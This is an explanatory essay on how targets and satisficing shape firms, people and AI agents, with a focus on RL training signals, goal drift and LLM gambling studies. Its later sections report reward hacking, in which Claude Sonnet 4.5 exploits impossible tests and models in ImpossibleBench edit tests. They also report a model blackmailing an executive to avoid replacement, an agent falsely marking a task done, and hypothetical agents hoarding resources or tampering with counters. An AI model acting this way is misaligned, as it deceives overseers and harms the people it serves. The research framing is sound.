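When all eight attempts pass, each reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update equals the standard deviation in the last column multiplied by the difference between the average directions in which the passing and the failing attempts pull the parameters. They call a group silent when its attempts all pass or all fail.

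Training keeps pushing for more reliability after the agent reaches 90 percent. If an agent always follows plan A, all eight attempts pass in about 43 percent of groups, and those groups give no training signal. Nearly all the other groups contain at least one failure to learn from. A single failure among eight attempts scores −2.65, the lowest score in the table. The share of groups with no signal rises to about 78 percent with plan B and about 99 percent with plan C. The pressure for more reliability weakens as failures become rarer, and it disappears only when the agent never fails.

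A saturated score does not show that an agent is satisfied, because an agent that fails all eight attempts gets the same zeros. The zeros mean that comparing the attempts provides no information for changing what the agent does on that task. If the agent passes every time by following plan C, the score does not push it back towards plan A, and it will probably keep securing extra resources on similar tasks.

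The agent's parameters may also keep changing because other tasks in the same training run still provide contrasts. A KL penalty, if the developer uses one, also affects the updates. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers collected 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. On these problems the reward signal vanished, and the KL penalty's pull towards the original model dominated the updates.

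Whether updates stop when every attempt in a group passes also depends on the training method. Bay and Yearick mention an alternative that compares each reward with a fixed number instead of the group average, so it still produces an update in that case.

### Why developers then supply harder tasks

Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, and calculated how often a group would be silent. The share was 44 percent with groups of 8 and 17 percent with groups of 64. For 11.2 percent of the problems, groups of any size would be silent, because the model had solved the problem in all of its attempts (7.2 percent) or in none (4.0 percent). In a simplified simulation of training, the silent share rose towards 100 percent as the model mastered its problems.

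A group in which all attempts pass or all fail uses computing time but teaches the model nothing, so developers discard such groups. *DAPO* found that the share of fully solved problems kept rising during training, so it drew extra problems to replace the groups it discarded. When it added this step to its other improvements, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 percent. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a method for training web research agents, applies a similar filter before each stage of training, keeping only questions that the agent answers correctly in one to seven of eight attempts.

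Filtering eventually leaves too few tasks, and developers then have to make harder ones. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, report that leading models solve many existing computer tasks on every attempt. Their team at Tencent built a system that makes a task harder by adding steps, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill, and repeats this for up to 15 generations. During training, the agent moves to the next version once more than 6 of its 8 attempts pass.

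The scheduling program, rather than the model, follows this satisficing rule, and meeting its clear target leads to more work. Over 200 training steps, two mid-sized models gained 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks. They also took more turns per attempt and wrote more in each turn. A developer who hoped a threshold reward would produce a low-effort agent should expect the opposite from this kind of training.

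However, an agent can work harder without being more ambitious. Each of the harder tasks still has a pass mark and an end, so an agent could learn from them to work for hours on a difficult job and then stop when it is done. This is compatible with limited ambition as long as the agent does not also learn to gather more than the job needs.

### What the reward leaves open

The training objective ranks policies by how often they pass. That ranking alone does not determine what the resulting agent wants, or whether it is useful to describe the agent as wanting anything. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a project that imagines how advanced AI might develop, lists several goals that training could produce in one hypothetical future system. The system might adopt the goals its developers wrote down, the goals they intended, or a distorted version of either. It might also pursue reward for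 its own sake, since trying to get rewarded is arguably the strategy that training rewards most.

All of these are possible in the paperclip task. One agent may care about having ten paperclips, and another about the scoring system recording ten. A third may have no goal beyond the job and just follow a routine of making twelve, checking them and handing them over. All three could pass eight times out of eight and receive identical scores. After training, the first might keep looking for ways to protect its paperclips, the second might tamper with the counter if it got access, and the third would stop.

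The same gap limits the pessimistic argument. Although the objective ranks plan C first, a trained agent may not follow plan C or look for its equivalent in a new situation. Developers train many agents on pass-or-fail tasks, and some of those agents still hand in unfinished work without checking it. A policy that fully served the objective would have followed at least plan B.

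## How past results and comparison with others move the target

A threshold reward has a fixed target, such as ten paperclips, until the developer changes it. People and firms, however, often revise their own targets. If a target rises after every success, reaching it stops the pursuit only briefly, so a limited-ambition AI needs a target that stays fixed. Whether it would have one depends on what raises human targets and whether anything raises an agent's target in the same way.

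### The updating rule

Researchers who study firms usually describe historical aspirations with a simple formula. Let A(t) be the target for year t and P(t−1) the previous year's result:

A(t) = αA(t−1) + (1−α)P(t−1)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the firm holds on to its old target. Suppose α is 0.7, the target starts at 100 and the firm achieves 120 every year. The next three targets are 106, 110.2 and 113.1. Each year the target covers 30 percent of the remaining distance to 120, so a result that was at first well above the target eventually only just exceeds it.

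The formula can lower the target as well as raise it. If the firm achieves only 80 every year, the targets fall to 94, 89.8 and 86.9. If it achieves exactly 100, the target does not move. Ambition therefore grows only if something, such as steady growth, keeps lifting results above the target. If results improve by 3 every year, the target eventually rises by 3 a year as well and stays 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 behind results.

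A satisficer's own stopping rule can also raise its target. Suppose Simon's homeowner is a dealer who sells many houses, with offers still spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000 and a first target of $15,000. The accepted offers average $17,500. With α at 0.7, the next target is $15,750 on average, and after ten sales it is about $19,000. The dealer needs two offers on average to get at least $15,000, but ten to get at least $19,000. By updating from its own successes, the satisficer has come to hold out for nearly the best price on the market. Only the cost of waiting, or a habit of cutting the target after a run of poor offers, would prevent this.

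### Adding the results of others

Cyert and March's formula also had a term for social aspirations. If C is the performance of comparable firms and the three weights add up to 1, then

A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1)

Suppose the old target has a weight of 0.6 and the firm's results and its peers' results each have a weight of 0.2. The firm achieves 120 every year and its peers achieve 150. The target moves from 100 to 114 in the first year and eventually settles at 135. Once it passes 120, the firm falls short every year, although its results haven't changed. If its peers achieve 100 instead, the target settles at 110 and the same results satisfy the firm indefinitely. The target would end up within reach if it followed only the firm's own steady results, but comparison with other firms can keep it out of reach.

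How the firm uses the comparison also matters. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, distinguish a fixed level of performance from a target tied to the average and a target tied to rank. Every firm in an industry can reach a fixed level, but if they all aim for the top quarter, three quarters of them must fail, however well they all perform. For an AI agent with a rank-based target, more effort would never become useless, because a rival could always overtake it.

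### Estimates from companies and simulated firms

In most studies of firms, researchers calculate the target from the formula rather than observe it, then check whether it predicts what the firm does. This is a weak test of how firms set targets. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, knew of only eight published studies that had measured targets directly.

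Luo and Shinkle studied the sales targets that American companies disclose when they explain their executives' bonuses. The 2016 cash bonus of Apple's chief executive, for example, depended partly on the company reaching $215.6 billion in sales. Using 2,109 yearly observations on 388 firms from 2006 to 2016, they estimated how a firm's target varied with three quantities from the year before.

| Quantity from the year before | Estimated weight |
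|---|---|
| The firm's sales target | 0.051 |
| The firm's actual sales | 0.844 |
| Median sales in its industry | 0.008 (not distinguishable from zero) |

With the other quantities held constant, an extra billion dollars of sales was associated with a target $844 million higher the following year. These firms gave their old targets very little weight. If the first two weights are rescaled to add up to 1, α is about 0.06, and the firm in the example would raise its target from 100 to almost 119 in a single year.

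The split between the weights on past targets and past sales is uncertain, because the two are almost perfectly correlated in these data (0.98). The result for peers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because median industry sales averaged about a twentieth of the sample firms' own sales, and a giant company has little reason to compare itself with a small one. Bonus targets are also partly the result of bargaining, in which managers gain from a low target, so the target need not be the level at which they would stop wanting more.

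*Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, a field study inside one company, did find an effect of peers. It related each unit's new target to its old target, to the gap between its result and that old target, and to the difference between its performance and that of similar units. The old target and the gap had positive effects, as the updating rule predicts. The difference from similar units had a negative effect, meaning that a unit ahead of its peers got a lower target than its own history would suggest and a unit behind them got a higher one, so comparison brought the targets closer together.

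Laboratory evidence also suggests that people adjust their goals in response to past results. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, asked groups to act as the top managers of simulated companies and tracked their goals over time. She compared the updating rule with models based on rational expectations, which assume that people use all available information to forecast without systematic error. Her results supported the updating rule, and the financial services study later replicated them with real targets.

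### Learning, habit and rank

The same formula could describe three quite different processes, and only one of them is something that any competent agent may need.

A decision-maker may be learning what is feasible. Suppose that the level a firm can achieve drifts a little each year, and that each year's result equals this level plus random noise. In the long run, the best estimate of the level follows the updating rule exactly. If K = 1 − α is the weight on the latest result, the best K satisfies

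K² / (1 − K) = variance of the yearly drift / variance of the noise

An α of 0.7 is right when the drift's variance is about 13 percent of the noise's. When conditions change faster, old results are a poorer guide, so K should be larger. Similarly, Luo and Shinkle found that firms in more volatile industries gave more weight to last year's sales and less to their old targets.

An agent's estimate of what is feasible affects its target only if its goal depends on that estimate. If the shop agent is instructed to earn $2,000 and discovers that it could earn $5,000, it learns that its job is easy, but this alone gives it no reason to earn the other $3,000. The target of Simon's homeowner does depend on the estimate, because the homeowner wants as much money as possible. An agent with a capped goal could learn just as much about the market without changing its target.

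The target can also affect how people learn. In *Aspiration Levels and Exploration Exploitation*, researchers randomly gave people a high or a moderate target, with no reward for reaching it, and had them choose repeatedly among uncertain research projects. People with the high target identified the best project more reliably and explored less widely, probably because several projects meet a moderate target and so look equally good, while few meet a high one.

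People also get used to gains. After a raise, the new salary soon feels normal, and going back to the old one would feel like a loss. This could produce the same sequence of 106, 110.2 and 113.1 even in someone who knew from the start that 120 was feasible. Training a language model does not require this process, although the training text includes many descriptions of people going through it.

Concern for rank is hard to separate from learning, because a rival's success is also evidence of what is possible. If another shop sells the same goods in the same town and earns twice as much, then earning twice as much is probably possible. An experimenter could tell the two apart by showing people the results of others whose circumstances are plainly different. Those results aren't evidence of what the people themselves could achieve, so if their targets still move, that suggests rank matters to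 them in itself. Comparison can also be a management tool. *Regulating Organizational Search* uses a computer model to study firms that set each unit's target by comparing it with other units. In such firms, a unit's target can follow other units' results even if nobody in the unit cares about rank.

An AI agent could still pick up any of these patterns through imitation. In business writing, companies often promise to beat last year's figures or overtake a competitor, so a model that writes a plan for a shop may include such a promise because plans usually do. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly this affects what agents do.

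### Models that choose their own goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions had a fixed, secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose which potion to attempt, picked the ingredients and learned whether the recipe was right. A surprise test on all the recipes followed. Nobody had promised the participants anything for learning the recipes, so they could choose how widely to explore.

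People tended to find one recipe after another and then rehearse the ones they knew in cycles. They brewed the chosen potion correctly in 40 percent of the learning rounds and in 64 percent of the test rounds on recipes they had been free to practise. They repeated the previous round's potion 54 percent of the time. The entropy of their choices, which measures how evenly they spread them, was 1.67. Choosing all six potions equally often would give 1.79.

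GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during learning, but their performance dropped sharply in the test. They had found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Molinaro and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking because the models collected successes without learning the game, even though the instructions offered no reward for success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, but improved a lot when the same puzzle was about acrobatic moves. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, also did poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, learned nearly all the recipes, chose easy potions about as often as people did and also rehearsed in cycles.

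These differences mostly persisted when the setup changed. Asking three of the models to reason step by step reduced the drop in the test for GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B but did not remove it, and asking GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the human participants helped little. Testing GPT-5.4, a later model that could operate the same screen as the participants, did not change the conclusions.

Moving on to a new potion after mastering one is roughly like raising a target after success, and on that reading most of the models were less ambitious than people. The comparison is limited because the players chose tasks, not a level of performance that would satisfy them. A model that brews the same easy potion a hundred times may not be modest, since an agent that wanted as many successes as possible and saw no reason to risk a failure would do the same.

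### Models that raise targets they have set

The most direct evidence on moving targets comes from a study of gambling, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which tested six language models, all small or by now old. In one game, a model started with $100 and in each round could either keep its money and leave or choose one of three gambles. The gambles paid 1.8 times the stake with a 50 percent chance, 3.6 times with a 25 percent chance, or 9 times with a 10 percent chance. All three lose an average of 10 cents per dollar bet, so a player who wants the highest expected balance should leave at once.

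When the prompt invited models to set their own target balance, they went bankrupt in about 36 percent of games, compared with about 19 percent otherwise. They also raised their targets during play far more often.

| Model | Raised its target, no goal prompt | Raised its target, goal prompt | Bankrupt, no goal prompt | Bankrupt, goal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4% | 64.6% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
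| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1% | 51.6% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 54.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.6% | 67.0% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0% | 20.0% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.2% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Without a goal prompt, the number of games with a raised target depends on what counts as a target. For the four commercial models, the main count includes phrases such as "reach $150". When Lee and colleagues counted only amounts that a model explicitly called its goal, target or aim, the share of games with a raised target was about zero without the prompt and roughly 30 to 37 percent with it. For LLaMA and Gemma, the count without the prompt is zero by design, because the game recorded a goal only when the prompt asked for one.

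A model that raises its target before reaching it may be correcting a first guess that was too low, so Lee and colleagues also counted separately the increases made after the balance had reached the existing target. In all four commercial models, the goal prompts still produced more of these increases than the other prompts did. Lee and colleagues report the direction of this effect but not its size, so the result shows that models raise targets they have already reached, but not how often. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200, then wrote that it would aim for at least $500 to have a buffer for future rounds.

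Raising the target is costly in a game like this. Continuing to play can't raise the expected balance above the current one, so a player with $100 has less than a 50 percent chance of reaching $200. From $200, the chance of reaching $500 is below 40 percent. A player who raises the target each time they reach it never chooses to leave, so the game ends only when they go bankrupt or the rounds run out. In this game, a player who maximizes expected money takes fewer risks than one who pursues a target.

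The prompts partly explain why the models revised their targets. Each round, the prompt gave the model its previous target and let it name another, and a model may treat that as a cue to revise. An agent given one fixed instruction at the start gets no such cue. But telling the models to maximize their reward did not increase bankruptcies in this game, so the goal prompt did more than push them harder to win.

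The slot machine in the same study pays three times the stake with a 30 percent chance, which again loses 10 percent on average. Each model played 3,200 games. When the stake was fixed at $10, bankruptcy rates ranged from 0 to 3 percent. When models could choose the stake, the rates ranged from 5 to 72 percent, and the goal prompt raised them further. Models that could choose also tended to bet a larger share of their balance after a win, by 28 percent on average after a single win. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues counted every decrease as zero.

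They also tested whether the models were copying what they read. Adding an example game to the prompt, in which a player kept increasing the bets, raised bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so copying from the prompt is an unlikely explanation. The behavior could still come from pretraining, because the training text will have included many gamblers who decided to go for a little more.

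### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

Agents usually get their goals from someone else and can drift away from them during a long job. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. An agent had instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock served only one of these goals. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that goes to stocks serving the assigned goal in an undisturbed run, minus that share in the disturbed run. For example, a fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2.

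All four models drifted under a plain statement of the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift considerably. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, for instance by explaining how profits would help pension funds, worked better than blunt demands.

Some of the news described competitors that were doing well while the agent's fund struggled. This seems to be the closest experiments on AI agents have come to social comparison, though it only loosely resembles it. The news arrived with investor complaints and other distractions, so its separate effect is unknown. An agent might also reasonably take a rival's success as evidence about what its employer wants. A direct test would vary only the rivals' scores and record the target the agent then sets. GRPO's group average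 is not a substitute for this test, since it compares attempts by the same model and the model never sees it.

Another part of the study comes close to testing whether an agent stops at a target. The agent's lasting goal was low emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then notice this and switch to the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after that point in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Across the models, failing to sell the old high-emission stocks was a bigger problem than buying new ones.

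Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were continuing a pattern. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length produced much less drift, so the length of the context was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies, as expected if the agent imitates its own record. The evidence is only suggestive, because most correlations were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, past behaviour can influence an agent without changing any target. A shop agent that has spent weeks raising earnings might carry on after reaching $2,000 because the previous hundred pages of its context show it doing so.

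Newer models resist the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when new models took over from GPT-4o-mini with the record of its drift in their context, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the assigned goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 rounds. The other models mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

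After 15 rounds, they also replaced the goal in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, but Claude reliably switched to the new one when it could reason before acting. The effect of an inherited record also depends on the task, since similar experiments with patients in a simulated emergency room gave different results.

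*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from a user's original instructions levelled off during long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered the level at which they settled. An owner who wants the shop agent to stop at $2,000 could easily have a program repeat the figure to it every day.

### Where a raised target can survive

A model with fixed parameters can carry a raised target forward only in its context, so deleting that text removes the target. Molinaro and colleagues' models learned about the potions from the game history in each prompt, and the game showed Lee and colleagues' models their last target. If the shop agent starts each month with an empty context and an instruction to earn $2,000, a good month cannot raise its target for the next one.

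Memory removes this protection. Suppose the agent keeps notes, earns $2,600 every month and sets its own targets by the updating rule with α at 0.7. Its next three targets are $2,180, $2,306 and about $2,394. No experiment described here shows an agent following that rule over months, but Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a record can influence even a different model that inherits it. That matters for agents that hand a long job to a successor with written notes, as Anthropic's engineers had their agents do. An owner could let the notes record prices and suppliers but keep the target in a separate file that the agent can read but not change, and have every new session start from that target.

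Continued training is harder to control, because it changes the parameters and leaves no line of text to correct. It can also raise performance without the agent having a target at all. Suppose that the shop agent's monthly earnings vary around $2,000 with a standard deviation of $400, and that the company retrains it every quarter on its better half of months. In a normal distribution, those months average about $2,320. If the retrained agent matches them, the company will pick the next examples from a higher range. The company is applying a historical aspiration, and the agent's results rise with it. (Whether training could make an AI that is satisfied want more is a separate worry, which concerns the designs that borrow aspiration levels.)

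The company could avoid this by retraining on every month that reached $2,000, however much more the agent earned. This removes the deliberate preference for the highest earnings, but successful months still average more than $2,000, just as the offers the house dealer accepts average more than the dealer's minimum. To keep earnings from creeping up, the company would also have to leave out the months that far exceeded $2,000.

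## What people, firms and AI agents do when they miss the target

Holding the shop agent's target at $2,000 keeps the agent from aiming higher over time, but it will still miss the target in some months. People and firms that miss a target often search harder for other options, and some take bigger risks or cheat. If AI agents react the same way, a modest target is safe only while the agent can reach it.

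### How a shortfall widens the search

In Cyert and March's theory, problemistic search starts close to current practice and widens only if nearby solutions fail. If a radio station's share of listeners drops below its target, its managers might first move a popular presenter to the morning. If the share stays low, they look further, perhaps at what stations in other cities do or at departments too weak to defend their budgets. Eventually they may consider changes they would once have dismissed as too risky, such as switching from country music to news.

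This theory had little evidence behind it for thirty years. INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020) recounts that in 1993 the organizational theorist Henrich Greve realized he could test it with radio station data he had gathered for another purpose. In a study published in 1998, he compared each station's market share with its own past share and its competitors' shares, then examined how the gaps related to whether the station made a risky format change.

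Stations below their targets were more likely to change than stations above them. The likelihood of change fell quickly as performance rose above the target, but increased only slowly as performance dropped further below it. Greve described the same pattern in a 2003 book that drew on several industries, including Japanese shipbuilding.

A study that fits a single straight line to all firms would miss this. Suppose the chance of a format change is 5 percent for stations four points above their target, 10 percent for stations exactly on target and 11 percent for stations four points below. A straight line fitted to these figures would show the chance rising by 3 percentage points when a station falls from its target to four points below, but the actual rise is 1. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*, point out that most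 studies of organizational risk-taking had assumed a single straight line, so evidence that firms seek risk below their targets was still "relatively rare".

Change and risk are also different, and Kacperczyk (2015) argues that much of this research has treated them as the same. A failing station that copies the country's most popular format makes a big change, but it may be taking less risk than if it had carried on as before.

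### When a shortfall produces caution

Some organizations become more rigid when they are in trouble. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that when vital interests are threatened, people take in less information and control moves to fewer people, higher up the hierarchy. Both effects push the organization towards whatever it already does best, even if that caused the trouble. They based this argument on earlier research on individuals, groups and organizations, and collected no new data. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still list which threats produce rigidity as a gap in the research.

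In work published in 1987 and 1992, James March and Zur Shapira suggested that risk-taking depends on which of two reference points a decision-maker is thinking about, the target or the survival point below which the firm fails. Someone who is below the target and thinking about it takes more risk, while someone thinking about survival takes less.

To see why, suppose the shop's earnings next month follow a normal distribution with an average of $1,700. Its target is $2,000, and it has to close if it earns less than $1,000. It can choose among three plans that differ only in how much earnings vary.

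| Standard deviation of earnings | Chance of reaching $2,000 | Chance of falling below $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| $300 | 15.9% | 1.0% |
| $600 | 30.9% | 12.2% |

A manager who looks only at the middle column chooses the last plan, and one who looks only at the right-hand column chooses the first. Even if the last plan lowered average earnings to $1,500, its 20 percent chance of reaching $2,000 would still be better than the first plan's. A decision-maker who counts only success or failure will therefore accept lower average earnings for a better chance of success. This follows from the two-valued scale and requires no emotion, so it applies to software as much as to people.

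Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested the role of attention in four randomized experiments. In the first, people who were focused on the target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it. The shipbuilding study offers some support from real firms. Audia and Greve reasoned that small firms are more likely to see poor performance as a threat to their existence. They found that small shipbuilders became less willing to expand their factories when they fell below their targets, while large ones did not pull back in the same way.

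An agent-run company has also retreated after poor results. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online marketplace and had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol run a new seller in it. Each agent held a permanent role, such as chief executive or head of advertising. New products ranked low in search results because they had no sales history, and advertising was a way for the seller to get its first sales. In one run, the chief executive and the heads of advertising and finance had instructions to tolerate short-term losses to learn about the market, while in the other they had no such guidance.

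| Over 26 weeks | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | about $50 | about $1,700 |
| Revenue | less than $200 | about $31,000 |
| Gross profit after advertising | −$7 | $1,913 |

The unguided firm stopped advertising when early returns were weak, so it never found out what would sell. Rigidity or short-sighted calculation would explain this equally well. When Zeng and colleagues tested the simulator separately, each extra dollar of advertising brought back only 53 cents during the period they measured, and some of the benefit came later through better search rankings. A firm that judged advertising by its immediate return therefore had good reason to stop. The firm also had no explicit earnings target to miss, and the comparison is based on a single pair of runs.

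Even so, the result counts against the idea that agents automatically become more aggressive when things go badly. It also shows that small differences in instructions may determine whether an agent holds back or persists. The two firms had the same starting state and market rules, but a few lines of instruction led one to spend $50 and the other $1,700.

The guided firm also searched close to its existing practice, as Cyert and March would expect. In week 11, the agent responsible for listings noticed which search phrases led to purchases and added them to the title of a phone charger, a method nobody had prescribed. Weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 units at the same price.

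### False reports after a near miss

A person who misses a target can also claim to have reached it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 students seven rounds of a word game, with one minute per round to make as many words as they could from seven letters. One group was told to do its best. The other two had a goal of nine words a round, which matched the top tenth of performances in a pilot study, and one of these groups could also keep $2 for each round in which they reached it.

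The students then checked their own words and reported, for each round, whether they had made nine. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and their reports into separate sealed boxes. In the last round, each student had different letters, which let the researchers match each workbook to its report without knowing anyone's name.

| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 |
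|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who made at least one false claim | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 14.8% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

The goals clearly increased false claims, while the small differences in the number of words could be due to chance. Carelessness is not a good explanation, because careless students would also have understated their results, and students with goals overstated theirs significantly more often. The goals increased false claims even without payment. The group with a goal but no payment made more false claims than the group without a goal, and the difference between the two groups with goals was too small to be conclusive.

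Students tended to lie when they had come close to the goal. Those with goals who made both false and honest reports averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds where they admitted falling short. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify to oneself, and that just missing a goal hurts more than missing it by a long way. Most students never made a false claim, and only one took an extra dollar without first claiming to have earned it, so they were not simply taking as much money as they could.

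The experiment used a hard goal, complete privacy and no penalty for lying, so it probably shows more cheating than a workplace with good checks would. But similar dishonesty does happen at work. Schweitzer and colleagues cite the retailer Sears, which set difficult goals for the staff of its car repair shops in the early 1990s. California's regulators found that the shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90 percent of the time. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, later argued that management research had overstated the benefits of goals and that goals cause systematic harm.

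Firms can also break the law when they exceed their targets. *Why "good" firms do bad things* (Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, 2010) examined environmental violations, anticompetitive behaviour, false claims and fraud by large American manufacturers in the S&P 500 between 1990 and 1999. Firms were more likely to break the law when they performed above their own aspirations or exceeded outsiders' expectations.

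One of their explanations is that some successful firms cheat to avoid a shortfall that has not yet happened. As Mishina and colleagues later described it for managers, a run of success raises the level of performance that executives and investors regard as normal. Growth cannot continue at the same rate forever, so a firm that is still doing very well can expect to disappoint soon. The other explanations are that executives gamble more freely with unexpected profits and that success makes them feel invulnerable.

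The study could count only the offences that came to light. Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of 'What Have You Done For Me Lately?'* reports that the study's sources included newspapers, and that firms on *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies accounted for 382 of the 469 incidents. Reporters probably watch famous companies more closely, so that share is weak evidence that famous companies offend more often. Closer coverage less easily explains why the same firms' record would worsen when their results improved, unless success also attracts more scrutiny.

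### A coding model that cannot pass its tests

The closest AI counterpart to the word game is a programming task with tests that no honest solution can pass. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic reported what happened inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it failed at such tasks. They first had the model write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, with 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. While the model read the stories back, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that appear in neutral text. They call the resulting direction in the model's internal space an emotion vector.

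A vector is useful only if it responds to more than the word it is named after. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the rest of the message stayed the same. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely to come next. None of this implies that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues state.

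In one of the impossible tasks, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit too short for any general solution. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, which gave correct sums but ran too slowly, and rose after each failure. The model then found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property that allowed a fast shortcut, though the shortcut would not work for lists in general. The vector peaked as the model considered using the shortcut and fell once the tests had passed.

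The researchers also used a method called steering, in which they added a vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, without changing the task. Across a set of similar tasks, adding "desperate" made reward hacking more common and adding "calm" made it less common. This is stronger evidence than the rise and fall alone, because it shows that the vectors' activity can affect whether the model cheats. But steering may push that activity well beyond its normal range, so the result does not show how much of the cheating in ordinary use the activity causes.

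The model's text was not a reliable warning of cheating. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more often, and its reasoning contained outbursts in capital letters and explicit questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. A supervisor who reads only the text could miss such cases, which is one reason Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors.

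The same vector also became active when the model noticed it was using up its token budget, where its effect could be helpful. In one case described in The Transmitter, the model told itself to be efficient and then continued with the remaining tasks. Pressure can therefore lead the model to economize or to cheat, depending on what the situation allows. In a third test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive responsible. It resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

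All of these results come from one model family, but cheating on impossible tests is more widespread. The 2025 benchmark ImpossibleBench changes the tests in ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes them. Leading models from several companies did this, some often. Giving models an explicit way to stop and report the conflict to a person greatly reduced cheating in some of them.

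Agents can also falsely report success in office work. In MiniCorp, the agent in charge of supply found 19 out-of-stock products still on sale and asked another agent to take them down. That agent sent detailed replies full of data and marked the job as complete, but took nothing down. There is no sign that a missed target caused this, so it shows only that agents can appear to succeed without cheating on a test.

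### A target out of reach in a simple model

Software with no human text in it can also react badly to an impossible target. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a satisficing rule for "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. The rule gives each option i the value

I(i) = ρ(i) × (r(i) − S)

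where ρ(i) is the share of all attempts that went to option i, r(i) is its average result so far and S is the target. The agent always chooses the option with the highest value.

Suppose the shop agent has contacted 100 customers, 80 by email with a success rate of 0.5 and 20 by telephone with a success rate of 0.3.

| Target | Value of email | Value of telephone | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
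| 0.45 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.2 × (−0.15) = −0.03 | Email |
| 0.60 | 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.08 | 0.2 × (−0.30) = −0.06 | Telephone |

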